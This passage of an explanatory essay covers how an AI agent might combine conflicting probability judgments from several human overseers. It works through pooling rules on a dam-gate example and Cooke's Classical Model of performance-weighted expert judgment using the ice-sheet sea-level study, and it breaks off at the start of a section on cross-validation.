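# Combining several overseers' answers when an AI agent asks for guidance

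## Why several answers differ, and the basic ways to combine them

An AI agent carries out tasks on people's behalf, often over many steps with nobody watching each one. When it is unsure what to do, it can pause and ask its overseers, the people it may consult and whose answers it should take into account. An agent with one overseer only has to understand the reply, but an agent with several will often get conflicting replies and needs a rule for turning them into one decision or for declining to do so.

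Statisticians and philosophers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of opinion pooling. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the literature on expert forecasts and finds no agreement on an optimal rule, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) concludes that no single strategy suits every occasion. The best method depends largely on why the people disagree.

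Suppose an agent runs a dam above a small town, and a storm is due overnight. If the agent opens the main gate now, the reservoir drops and can hold the storm water, but the release floods some farms just below the dam. If the gate stays shut, the farms stay dry unless the reservoir overflows, which would also flood the town. The agent asks three overseers (a hydrologist, the dam's engineer and a district official) whether to open the gate before the storm. The hydrologist says no, but the other two say yes.

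### Four reasons for disagreement

One possibility is random error. All three may have worked from the same forecast and the same tables, and one of them made a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends with the same information split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Errors of this kind tend to cancel when many people answer independently. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, trace this observation to Francis Galton, who collected the entries in a contest to guess the weight of an ox and found that their average was closer to the truth than the winning entry. If n people give unbiased estimates with independent errors of variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If they all read the same faulty rain gauge, their errors are not independent,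 and averaging won't remove them.

The overseers may also hold different evidence. The hydrologist has seen the river gauges upstream, the engineer knows that a spillway has jammed, and the official has a newer forecast. Each answer may be reasonable given what that person knows. Averaging is a sensible start here too, since every piece of evidence affects the result, but it can give the evidence too little weight, as the arithmetic below shows.

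The overseers may also have read the question differently. "Before the storm" could mean before rain falls in the hills or before the flood reaches the dam some hours later, and "open" could mean fully or slightly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that if exactly one of several readings applies and nobody knows which, the correct overall probability is the average of the answers, each weighted by the chance that its reading is the right one. But the agent can usually ask again, and a clearer question removes the uncertainty about which reading applies, while averaging leaves it in place.

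Finally, the overseers may want different things. Suppose all three agree on the chance of an overflow, 30%, and on the damage in each case. The hydrologist thinks it wrong to flood the farms on purpose to spare other people a risk. The official thinks it right because more people live in the town. This is a value disagreement, a difference over what is worth having or permitted that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. An agent can put numbers on the two positions and average them, but there is no true answer for the average to approach.

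Early work on pooling set this problem aside. When the statistician Mervyn Stone introduced the opinion pool in 1961, he assumed, as McAndrew and colleagues recount, that the experts shared a utility function, meaning that they ranked the possible outcomes alike. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) make a related distinction between epistemic grounds for a pooling rule (it tracks the truth) and procedural grounds (it represents the members fairly). An average of conflicting values can be defended on procedural grounds, as a compromise people can live with, but not on epistemic grounds.

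The agent cannot tell from one no and two yeses which of these causes is at work, partly because of the question it asked. An overseer who answers "Should I open the gate?" combines a belief about the water and a judgment about how much risk justifies flooding the farms in a single yes or no. Overseers can even give the same answer for opposite reasons, as a later section discusses. The agent would do better to ask how likely the reservoir is to overflow if the gate stays shut. That question is factual, so people can in principle check the answers against what happens. Even if the agent opens the gate, engineers can work out from the measured inflow how high the water would have risen.

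### Probabilities, percentiles and calibration

Asked that way, the hydrologist says 5%, the engineer 30% and the official 60%. Each answer is a probability judgment, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a person thinks something is.

One cannot tell from a single storm whose estimate was good, because an event with a 5% chance does sometimes happen. But calibration can be tested over many judgments. Bang and Frith give the standard definition, that a well-calibrated person who reports a 70% chance of being correct is correct 70% of the time. Most people are less well calibrated and tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Calibration is also only part of skill. Someone who knows that one storm in ten overflows the dam, and answers 10% before every storm, is calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the dangerous storms from the others.

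A single probability can't describe an expert's uncertainty about a quantity such as the height of the water, so analysts ask for percentiles. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the usual format. The expert names a 5th percentile, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below; a 50th percentile, or median, which it is equally likely to fall above or below; and a 95th percentile, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The 5th and 95th percentiles enclose a 90% range. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall outside such ranges. Analysts can test this with calibration questions, whose answers they know or soon will.

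### Three rules, worked on the dam

The three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. Their weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are never negative and sum to 1, so equal weights are each one third.

The linear pool is the plain weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

For the dam this gives (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.317, or about 32%.

The geometric pool, for a yes/no question, averages on a different scale. Turn each probability into odds, p / (1 − p), and take the natural logarithm to get the log-odds. Then average the log-odds and convert back:

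log-odds of the pool = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1−p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1−p₃))

The three log-odds are −2.94, −0.85 and 0.41. Their average is −1.13, which corresponds to odds of 0.323 and a probability of about 24%.

A majority vote counts only yes or no, so each overseer needs a threshold probability above which to vote yes. To set aside differences in values for now, suppose all three agree that an overflow would do four times the damage of flooding the farms, and that opening the gate would prevent it. If flooding the farms counts as 1 unit of damage, the expected damage is 4p with the gate shut and 1 with it open, so opening is better whenever p, the probability of an overflow, is above 25%. The hydrologist votes no and the other two vote yes, so the gate opens.

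| Rule (equal weights) | Result | Gate, with the line at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32% | open |
| Geometric pool | 24% | shut |
| Majority vote | 2 of 3 for opening | open |

Whether the same three opinions open the gate therefore depends on the formula used to combine them. With a threshold of 50%, all three rules would have kept it shut, and nobody would have noticed that they differ. Tammet and colleagues give a similar example with two reports, 0.3 and 0.8. The linear pool gives 0.55, the geometric pool gives 0.57, and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. All three are above one half, so a test that only counts correct yes/no decisions at one half cannot separate them.

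The linear and geometric pools differ mainly when an answer is extreme. If the hydrologist had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear pool would have fallen from 32% to 30%, and the geometric pool from 24% to 8%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that experts' low probabilities have more influence under logarithmic pooling, another name for geometric pooling. This is useful if the hydrologist has just learned that an empty reservoir upstream will catch most of the flood, but harmful if the hydrologist typed the number in a hurry. The same work reports that the geometric pool usually does better than the linear pool on real forecasting data, but also that plain linear averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

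Neither average makes full use of separate evidence. Suppose one in ten storms like this one overflows the dam, and all three overseers know it. Compared with that 10%, the engineer's 30% suggests evidence of an overflow, and the official's 60% suggests stronger evidence. If their evidence and the hydrologist's are independent given the outcome, and each has judged it correctly, we should multiply the three odds and then divide by the starting odds twice, because all three answers include the starting odds and they should count only once. Extending Tammet and colleagues' formula from two reports to three gives odds of 0.0338 × 9² = 2.74, or a probability of 73%, which is far above both averages.

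Multiplication assumes that the overseers' evidence is independent. If the engineer and the official were alarmed by the same radio bulletin, multiplying counts the bulletin twice. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when people share their information and multiplication when each has private information, and they defend linear pooling on procedural grounds only. An agent will rarely know how much its overseers' evidence overlaps. Forecasters have used a rougher correction called extremizing, which pushes a pooled probability away from 50% to make up for evidence that averaging has diluted.

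Majority vote discards the most information, because an overseer who is 26% confident in an answer counts the same as one who is 99% confident. It still reduces random error. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time.

### Averaging ranges is not averaging beliefs

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges for a quantity can produce a range that every expert considers unlikely. Suppose the agent asks two experts how many centimetres of water will go over the top of the dam. One gives a 90% range of 0 to 1, and the other gives 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. This puts 90% of the probability on an interval to which each expert gave at most 5%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke,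 Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses these numbers to illustrate the problem.

Averaging the distributions works differently. For every height x, take each expert's probability that the water stays at or below x, and average those probabilities. At 5 centimetres the first expert says at least 95% and the second at most 5%, so the pool is near 50%. The pooled 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11. That is wide, but it is an honest picture of two people who flatly disagree. In symbols, with F for an expert's cumulative distribution:

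- averaging distributions (the linear pool): F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x), at each value x
- averaging percentiles: F⁻¹(q) = ½F₁⁻¹(q) + ½F₂⁻¹(q), at each probability q

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference through the variance. With two experts and equal weights, the linear pool's variance is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means. For the dam, that last term is 10²/4 = 25, much larger than the average of the variances. The distance between the means doesn't affect the variance of the percentile average. If the second expert had said 100 to 101, the percentile average would have been 50 to 51, still one centimetre wide.

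The choice matters even to someone who only wants a best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was quite close to 200. Across 49 expert panels, Cooke found that a standard statistical test at the 5% level would reject the percentile average as inaccurate in 28 panels, and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2.

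Percentile averaging still has defenders. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as the linear pool, but the result is always less spread out. This can be an advantage, because McAndrew and colleagues cite a proof that the linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is too wide. In forecasts of Covid deaths, Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, found each method better for different parts of the distribution. Whether a result that is too wide is worse than one that is too narrow probably depends on how good the individual ranges are. In Cooke's panels, only 140 of 530 experts would have passed the 5% test themselves, so the linear pool's extra width was mostly helpful. For an agent that knows nothing about its overseers' calibration,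 a result that is too narrow is the greater risk.

### How to weight the people, and whether to combine at all

Every formula above contains weights, and setting them equal is itself a choice. If the hydrologist gets 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the linear pool falls from 32% to 21%, so the gate stays shut. Equal weights require no information about the participants, but *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that they leave the result open to uninformed or malicious ones. Choosing unequal weights requires some reason to trust one person more than another. People normally go by seniority and a confident manner, but Bang and Frith warn that confidence can mislead even when nobody means to deceive. A record on questions with known answers is better evidence, if one exists. Each person's weight in a linear pool must also generally stay the same for every event,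 because otherwise the pooled probabilities may not add up, as Dietrich and List point out. The agent therefore can't trust the hydrologist more about rain and the engineer more about gates within one linear pool.

The other choice is whether to combine the answers at all. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* has an invented example, similar to the dam, in which two experts judge the chance that a dike will fail. One's best guess is 5% and the other's is 85%. Pooling their distributions with equal weight gives a median of 46% and a 90% range from 2% to 90%. The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to see how anyone responsible for the dike could use the result, and the median doesn't show the most useful fact, that the two experts see the dike in completely different ways.

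An agent can preserve that fact by keeping the answers as a range, one of the options Elkin and Pettigrew survey. For the dam, the range is 5% to 60%. If the whole range were above the 25% threshold, any average would be high enough to open the gate, and the agent wouldn't need to choose between averages. But the threshold falls inside the range, so the decision depends on whom the agent believes and which formula it uses. That is a good reason to go back and ask the overseers what they have seen, or to open the gate partway while there is still time. If they turn out to agree about the water but disagree about the farms, more evidence about the storm won't help, and the agent needs to know who has the authority to decide.

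## Weighting experts by tested performance: the ice-sheet study

For more than thirty years, risk analysts have weighted experts by their record on questions with known answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first set out a standard way of collecting expert estimates in 1975, but the experts differed widely and there was no agreed way to decide whose numbers to use. Colson and Cooke recount that the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 to score experts against data. The resulting method is called the Classical Model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks how well the data fit it.

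In 2018 a group that included Cooke used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and published every expert's scores.

### The experts and their questions

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, wanted a probability distribution for how much water Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica will add to the oceans. Computer models couldn't supply one, partly because satellites have observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years. So the researchers asked 22 glaciologists, 13 at a two-day workshop in Washington and 9 at another near London. They chose people who had published on the subject in roughly the previous five years and avoided taking several from the same research group. Nine others declined or couldn't come.

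Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for three processes on each ice sheet: the build-up of snow, the runoff of meltwater and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C by 2100, and for four dates from 2050 to 2300. The researchers specified temperatures rather than emissions so that the answers would not depend on how strongly each expert expected the climate to respond to carbon dioxide. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them alone, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

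Because nobody can check an answer about 2100 today, the experts also gave percentiles for 16 calibration questions from glaciology, whose true answers the analysts could look up. Bamber and colleagues' briefing note gives an example from an earlier study, which asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/10, in kilograms per square metre. A glaciologist wouldn't be expected to remember that figure, but a good one should usually be able to give a range that contains it.

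### Scoring accuracy

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the percentiles are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. These expected shares are the hypothesis, written p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Colson and Cooke begin with a simpler test that counts only the true values outside the 90% range. With ten questions a well-calibrated expert should expect one. The chance of three or more is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The full score uses all four intervals. Let s be the observed shares and N the number of calibration questions. The distance between s and p is their relative information, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

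I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), summed over the four intervals

If the hypothesis is true and the answers are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when N is large. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the chance that such a variable would be at least as large as the figure observed:

accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

An expert's calibration score is near 1 if the true answers to the calibration questions fell about where the expert's percentiles implied, and near 0 if chance alone is very unlikely to explain the mismatch.

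| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

For expert A, each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0693 and each inner one 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0471. The four add up to 0.0444, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives a statistic of 0.89, with a p-value of 0.83. Expert B's 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, so the outer intervals contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.5375 each and the inner ones 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.1622 each. The sum is 0.7507, the statistic is 15.0 and the p-value is about 0.0018.

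Both patterns come from Hanea and Nane (2021), *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, although they put the second score at around 0.01, which is higher than their own formula gives. They point out that the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because half a true value can't fall in each tail. A perfect score of 1 requires at least twenty questions.

Hanea and Nane also give an example of why small differences in score should be treated with caution. Suppose another expert gives the same ranges as A but different medians for four questions, and those four medians are exactly the true values. A true value equal to the median counts as below it, so the pattern becomes 1, 6, 2, 1 and this expert scores 0.39, compared with A's 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above roughly 0.05 is good calibration and that finer differences mean little. The chi-square distribution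 is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. But the Classical Model still uses these scores, including their fine differences, to set the weights.

### Scoring informativeness

An expert can get a decent accuracy score with ranges too wide to be useful, so accuracy alone isn't enough. If all ten true values fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the formula above gives 0.55. The same proportions over a hundred questions would give about 0.0001, but few panels answer that many.

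The second score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. A flat distribution over that interval serves as the background. (If the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale.) The expert's own distribution spreads 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability evenly within the four intervals. If rᵢ is the share of the background that lies in interval i, then

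informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

An expert whose percentiles match the flat background scores zero. In Hanea and Nane's examples, which use percentages on a background from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. An expert with percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, although the 90% range is three times as wide, because that expert put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

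The informativeness score uses the true value only to set the background. Experts can raise their score by moving their three percentiles closer together. The score also depends on the other experts' answers, since one extreme answer stretches the background for everybody. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore warns against comparing informativeness across studies.

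### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if accuracy is below a cutoff α:

weight ∝ accuracy × informativeness, if accuracy ≥ α; otherwise 0

The analyst divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1, and uses them in a linear pool of the experts' distributions.

Without the cutoff, if A and B were equally informative, B's weight would be 0.0018 / (0.8283 + 0.0018), or 0.2%. If B were three times as informative as A, its weight would rise to 0.0054 / (0.8283 + 0.0054), or only 0.65%. To match A's weight, B would have to be about 460 times as informative. Informativeness doesn't vary that much. Cooke reports that within a panel it typically varies by a factor of less than three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. He chose the measure partly so that experts could not make up for poor accuracy by giving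 narrow ranges.

The ice-sheet scores follow the same pattern. Two experts had misread the questions, and the researchers left their answers out. These are six of the other twenty, with the cutoff at 0.01:

| Expert | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.96 | 0 |
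| 2 | 0.00000001 | 1.99 | 0 |

Expert 14 gets slightly more weight than expert 3 because expert 14 is more informative. The experts in the bottom two rows gave the narrowest distributions of the six and had the worst accuracy, a pattern that indicates overconfidence. Eight experts passed the cutoff. Without the cutoff, the twelve who failed would have shared about 0.7% of the weight, so in this study multiplying by accuracy had already nearly excluded them.

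### Why there is a cutoff

Weights give experts a motive to misstate their beliefs. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert gets the highest expected score by stating her true beliefs, and only by doing so. Informativeness fails this requirement because an expert can raise it without limit by narrowing her ranges. Narrower ranges also lower her accuracy, but on a fixed set of questions the p-value never quite reaches zero, so narrow enough ranges could in principle still raise her weight.

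The cutoff prevents this in the long run. If an expert states her true percentiles, she should expect her p-value to be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will fall below a cutoff of 0.01 only about 1% of the time. If she states other percentiles, she should expect the p-value to approach zero as she answers more questions. Once it is below the cutoff, her weight is zero, however narrow her ranges are. Bamber and colleagues explain that the theory requires a positive cutoff but doesn't fix its value.

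The qualifier "in the long run" is a limitation. Cooke cites simulations in which ten questions revealed only large differences in accuracy. An expert who narrows her ranges a little probably won't be penalized in a test of that size.

Forecasters use simpler proper rules that score each prediction separately and add up the results. Cooke objects that a rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. Suppose someone gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. A rule that scores each toss separately gives the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that 50% was wrong. The Classical Model can detect such a mismatch because it scores the whole set of answers together.

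Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pool the best combined score. To find it, they pool everyone's answers, score the pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, drop the least accurate person, and repeat. For the ice sheets, this procedure would have kept only experts 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.01 instead, so that the pool would include experts from both workshops. The resulting pool of eight scored almost as well as the pool of two, 0.48 against 0.49.

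### What the pool gave, and what the weights changed

With 5 °C of warming, the performance-weighted pool gives a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 51 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. With 2 °C, the median is 26 cm and the 95th percentile is 81 cm. When Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warmer water, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land, the total for 5 °C had a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report gave a likely range of only 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets under high emissions.

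Weighting the experts equally gives different numbers, and the size of the difference depends on who is in the pool. The figures below are in centimetres, for 5 °C of warming by 2100. They leave out about 8 cm that the ice sheets would add if they kept losing ice at the 2000–2010 rate.

| Pool | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty, equal weights* | 12 | 81 | 177 | 86 |
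| Experts 3 and 14, performance weights* | 1 | 51 | 130 | 56 |
| Eight experts, equal weights | −1 | 46 | 179 | 63 |
| Eight experts, performance weights | −1 | 43 | 170 | 59 |

*These two rows treat the processes on the ice sheets as independent, which makes the ranges narrower.

The means allow the fairest comparison, because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent. Replacing all twenty experts with the eight, still equally weighted, lowers the mean by 23 cm. Weighting the eight by performance lowers it by only another 4 cm, so most of the difference comes from excluding the other twelve. Those twelve must have expected about a metre on average, well above the average for the eight.

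A trial of the method on the earlier study's nine experts, for 3 °C of warming, had produced a similar result. The mean fell from 62 cm with equal weights to 34 cm with performance weights, which gave only two of the nine experts any weight.

The lower number isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The calibration questions tested how well people express their uncertainty about glaciology, and nobody will know the sea level of 2100 for decades. On the 16 calibration questions, the pool of eight had an accuracy of 0.63, against 0.13 for equal weights on all twenty, and it was also more informative. But those same questions were also used to set the weights. The next section covers whether performance weights still do better on questions that weren't used to set them, and how stable the ice-sheet weights are.

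As with the two dike experts, the pooled median hides a disagreement, this time between the two experts with the most weight, both of whom had passed the test comfortably. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) re-examined the same answers in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* and found that, in the 5 °C case, expert 3 expected 79 cm on average and expert 14 only 43 cm.

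The experts also judged how the processes move together, such as how likely Greenland's runoff is to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if its discharge does. The researchers had no test of this skill, so they weighted these judgments by the experts' scores for percentiles. Hanea and Nane mention two studies that compared how well experts do at the two tasks, and both indicated that experts who do better at one tend to do worse at the other. The judgments matter a great deal for the worst cases. In the reanalysis by Kurowicka and colleagues, they raised the chance of more than two metres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone from 1% to nearly 5%. The weights may therefore be least reliable for the worst cases, which coastal planners care about most.

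### Rational consensus and the objections to it

Cooke's case for the method doesn't rest only on its scores. Experts who disagree about ice can still agree on how to settle whose numbers to use, provided they commit themselves before they see the outcome. He calls this rational consensus and proposes four conditions for it:

- Scrutability, or accountability: other people can inspect the data and repeat the calculation.
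- Empirical control: the experts' numbers have to face a test against observations.
- Neutrality: the method gives experts a reason to state what they really believe.
- Fairness: the analyst doesn't rank the experts before seeing how they do.

The ice-sheet study meets these conditions fairly well. The supplement lists the participants by name and gives their scores under code numbers. The calibration questions provide empirical control, the cutoff supports neutrality, and all the experts started equal, whatever their reputation.

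Hanea and Nane report that some specialists still reject the Classical Model. Cooke answers that anyone who accepts the four conditions but not the method "incurs a burden of proof" to name a further condition that the method violates, and Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so. Cooke's demand on the critics seems too strong to me.

Several rules can meet all four conditions. An analyst can inspect an equally weighted pool and test it on the same calibration questions, and using it doesn't require prejudging any expert. Cooke himself compares the design of a pooling method to that of a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but isn't determined by them. If that comparison holds, a critic can accept the four conditions and prefer another design without having to propose a fifth.

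Another objection is that giving experts zero weight silences them. Hanea and Nane reply that these experts still help to set the background range for every question, and that others in the pool have usually contributed the same knowledge. The first point is true but minor, because helping to set a range gives an expert much less influence than having their probabilities counted. The second can't have been entirely true in the ice-sheet study, where leaving out twelve experts lowered the mean by 23 cm.

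The method works only if people who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the questions that matter. The most fundamental objection is that no calculation within a single study can check this assumption. Its plausibility depends on how the analyst chooses the calibration questions.

### What an agent could use as calibration questions

The agent at the dam has an advantage over the people who ran the ice-sheet study because it keeps logs. On Monday it can ask its overseers for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of Thursday's peak inflow, and on Friday it can read the actual peak from the gauge. An agent that maintains software could ask how many requests will fail in the first hour after an update, and one that buys supplies could ask how many days a delivery will take.

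Only some logged numbers make good test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that ask for predictions in the same field as the real question and can be checked soon afterwards. Their example is a panel that meets in November to judge vaccination rates, when the only official report on recent years is due in December. Past results from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are acceptable, and past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because they test memory rather than an expert's skill in reasoning about what she doesn't know.

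Hanea and Nane also want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because good performance on one kind of task may not carry over to another. This is awkward for an agent, since much of what it logs is yes or no, such as whether a payment went through or a test failed. The usual Classical Model handles only quantities. A version for yes/no events needs many more questions, and analysts have rarely used it. The dam agent would do better to ask for the height of the water than for the chance of an overflow.

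The original advice was to use eight to ten test questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions. They find that the chi-square approximation works well with a hundred test questions, but they call that many infeasible for a panel. An agent could reach a hundred in a year by asking two a week, but people learn over a year. An overseer who keeps seeing true values outside her ranges will widen them, which is good for the dam but makes her old scores a poor guide to her present skill. The agent would have to give recent answers more weight, which would leave it with fewer answers to rely on.

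Some difficulties are peculiar to an agent that acts on the answers:

- Its actions can change the outcome. If it opens the gate, the reservoir doesn't overflow, and a naive log would count against whoever predicted an overflow. Inflow is a safer quantity to ask about, because the gate doesn't affect it.
- The outcomes may not be independent, as the p-value requires. Ten questions about a single storm are closer to one question than to ten.
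- Overseers may have read the log. A question about last month's peak then tests who looked it up.
- Whoever picks the questions influences the weights. Twelve questions about rain and three about gates will favour the hydrologist over the engineer. Overseers should be able to see the list afterwards, and someone other than the agent should probably set the mix.

Logs also contain the fewest examples of the situations where advice matters most. The agent may see fifty ordinary storms before one that threatens the town. If an overseer is well calibrated on those fifty, that is useful evidence about her judgment, but nobody has tested her on the kind of storm the agent most needs to ask about.

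### Why a question about values has no answer key

The agent can't score the overseers when they agree about the water and differ only over whether it is right to flood the farms. To compute accuracy, it has to count how many true values fell in each interval, but here it has no true value to count, since no gauge reading on Friday will show whether the hydrologist was right about the farms.

Colson and Cooke describe the ideal subject for expert judgment as something that people could measure in theory but not in practice, like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. What the farms are worth compared with the town's safety can't be measured even in theory. Even if such questions have true answers, as some philosophers hold, an answer key has to be something that all the overseers accept as settling the matter, and people who disagree about values don't agree on what would settle it. Colson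 and Cooke note that experts can also supply preferences, but they leave these out of their account of the method.

If an agent substituted the majority's view for the correct answer, each person's score would measure how closely they conform to the majority. The agent could instead ask overseers to predict what share of the farmers will say next year that the release was justified. This is a good calibration question, since a survey would answer it, and an overseer who predicts the result well understands the farmers. But the survey would show only what the farmers think, and the townspeople might disagree.

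The weight the agent already gives each overseer is the most tempting substitute, but a poor one. If the hydrologist has earned 80% of the weight on inflow questions, a careless design would also give her 80% on whether to open the gate. Her answer to that question depends partly on how much she thinks the farms are worth, and her record doesn't test that judgment. She would decide for the district official and everyone he represents because she is good at predicting inflow.

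Values can affect the factual answers too. Proper scoring gives the hydrologist a reason to be honest on questions that will affect her weight, but she still has an interest in the outcome of a real decision. If she thinks it wrong to flood the farms, she could answer the calibration questions honestly for months and then, on the night of the storm, say 5% when she believes 20%. Scoring her answers on real decisions as well would reduce the temptation, but one understated probability among a hundred answers would hardly change her score.

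## Do performance weights beat equal weights? The test on 49 expert panels

Performance weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them. In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44. But they calculated the scores on the same questions and with the same formula used to set the weights, accuracy multiplied by informativeness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the formula may have automatically favoured Cooke's method, and that the result is little evidence of how the weights would perform on other questions.

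An out-of-sample test scores pools on questions that were not used to set the weights. The questions that experts are hired to answer would be ideal, but the true answers rarely become known. So researchers hold back some of the calibration questions, set the weights with the rest, and score both pools on those they held back. This is called cross-validation, and the results depend a good deal on how it is done.

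### Removing one question at a time

The decision analyst Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008. For each question, he recalculated the weights without it, then used the reweighted pool to predict its answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about 21% of the time.

Cooke replied that the test is biased against performance weights. When the analyst removes a question, the experts who answered it badly gain weight in the pool that then has to predict it. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss and the other gives it 20%. The analyst weights them in proportion to the probability each gave to the tosses seen so far. This rule is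 simpler than the Classical Model's score but behaves similarly. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the weights are equal and the pool gives tails a 50% chance.

If one tail is removed, the first expert's probability for the remaining tosses is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the second's, so the weights become 4/5 and 1/5. The pool's probability of heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the tail it has to predict. Removing a head has the mirror-image effect. Over ten tosses, the probability that the pools give to the actual outcomes is multiplied by (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about a hundredth.

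The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on a record with exactly as many heads as tails. With two tosses of a fair coin, the tosses differ half the time, and the removed toss gets a probability of 0.32. The other half of the time they match, and it gets 0.68. A fresh toss would also get 0.32 or 0.68 equally often, so the test is fair when averaged over all the records the coin could produce. The test also detects a real loss of accuracy. Because the pool's weights change with chance results, its forecast switches between 0.68 and 0.32, and it predicts worse in the long run than a pool that always gives 0.5.

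This only partly defends Clemen's test, because the Classical Model scores answers as a set rather than one at a time. Colson and Cooke also point out that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more, so each prediction comes from a noticeably different pool.

Later tests of this kind gave mixed results. In 2008, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng tested 28 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. A year later, they extended the test to 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke note large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published scores for the same studies, and say that nobody has reported checking Lin and Cheng's code against the standard software. These discrepancies may explain the change in results, but they don't show what a corrected test would have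 found.

### Holding back more questions

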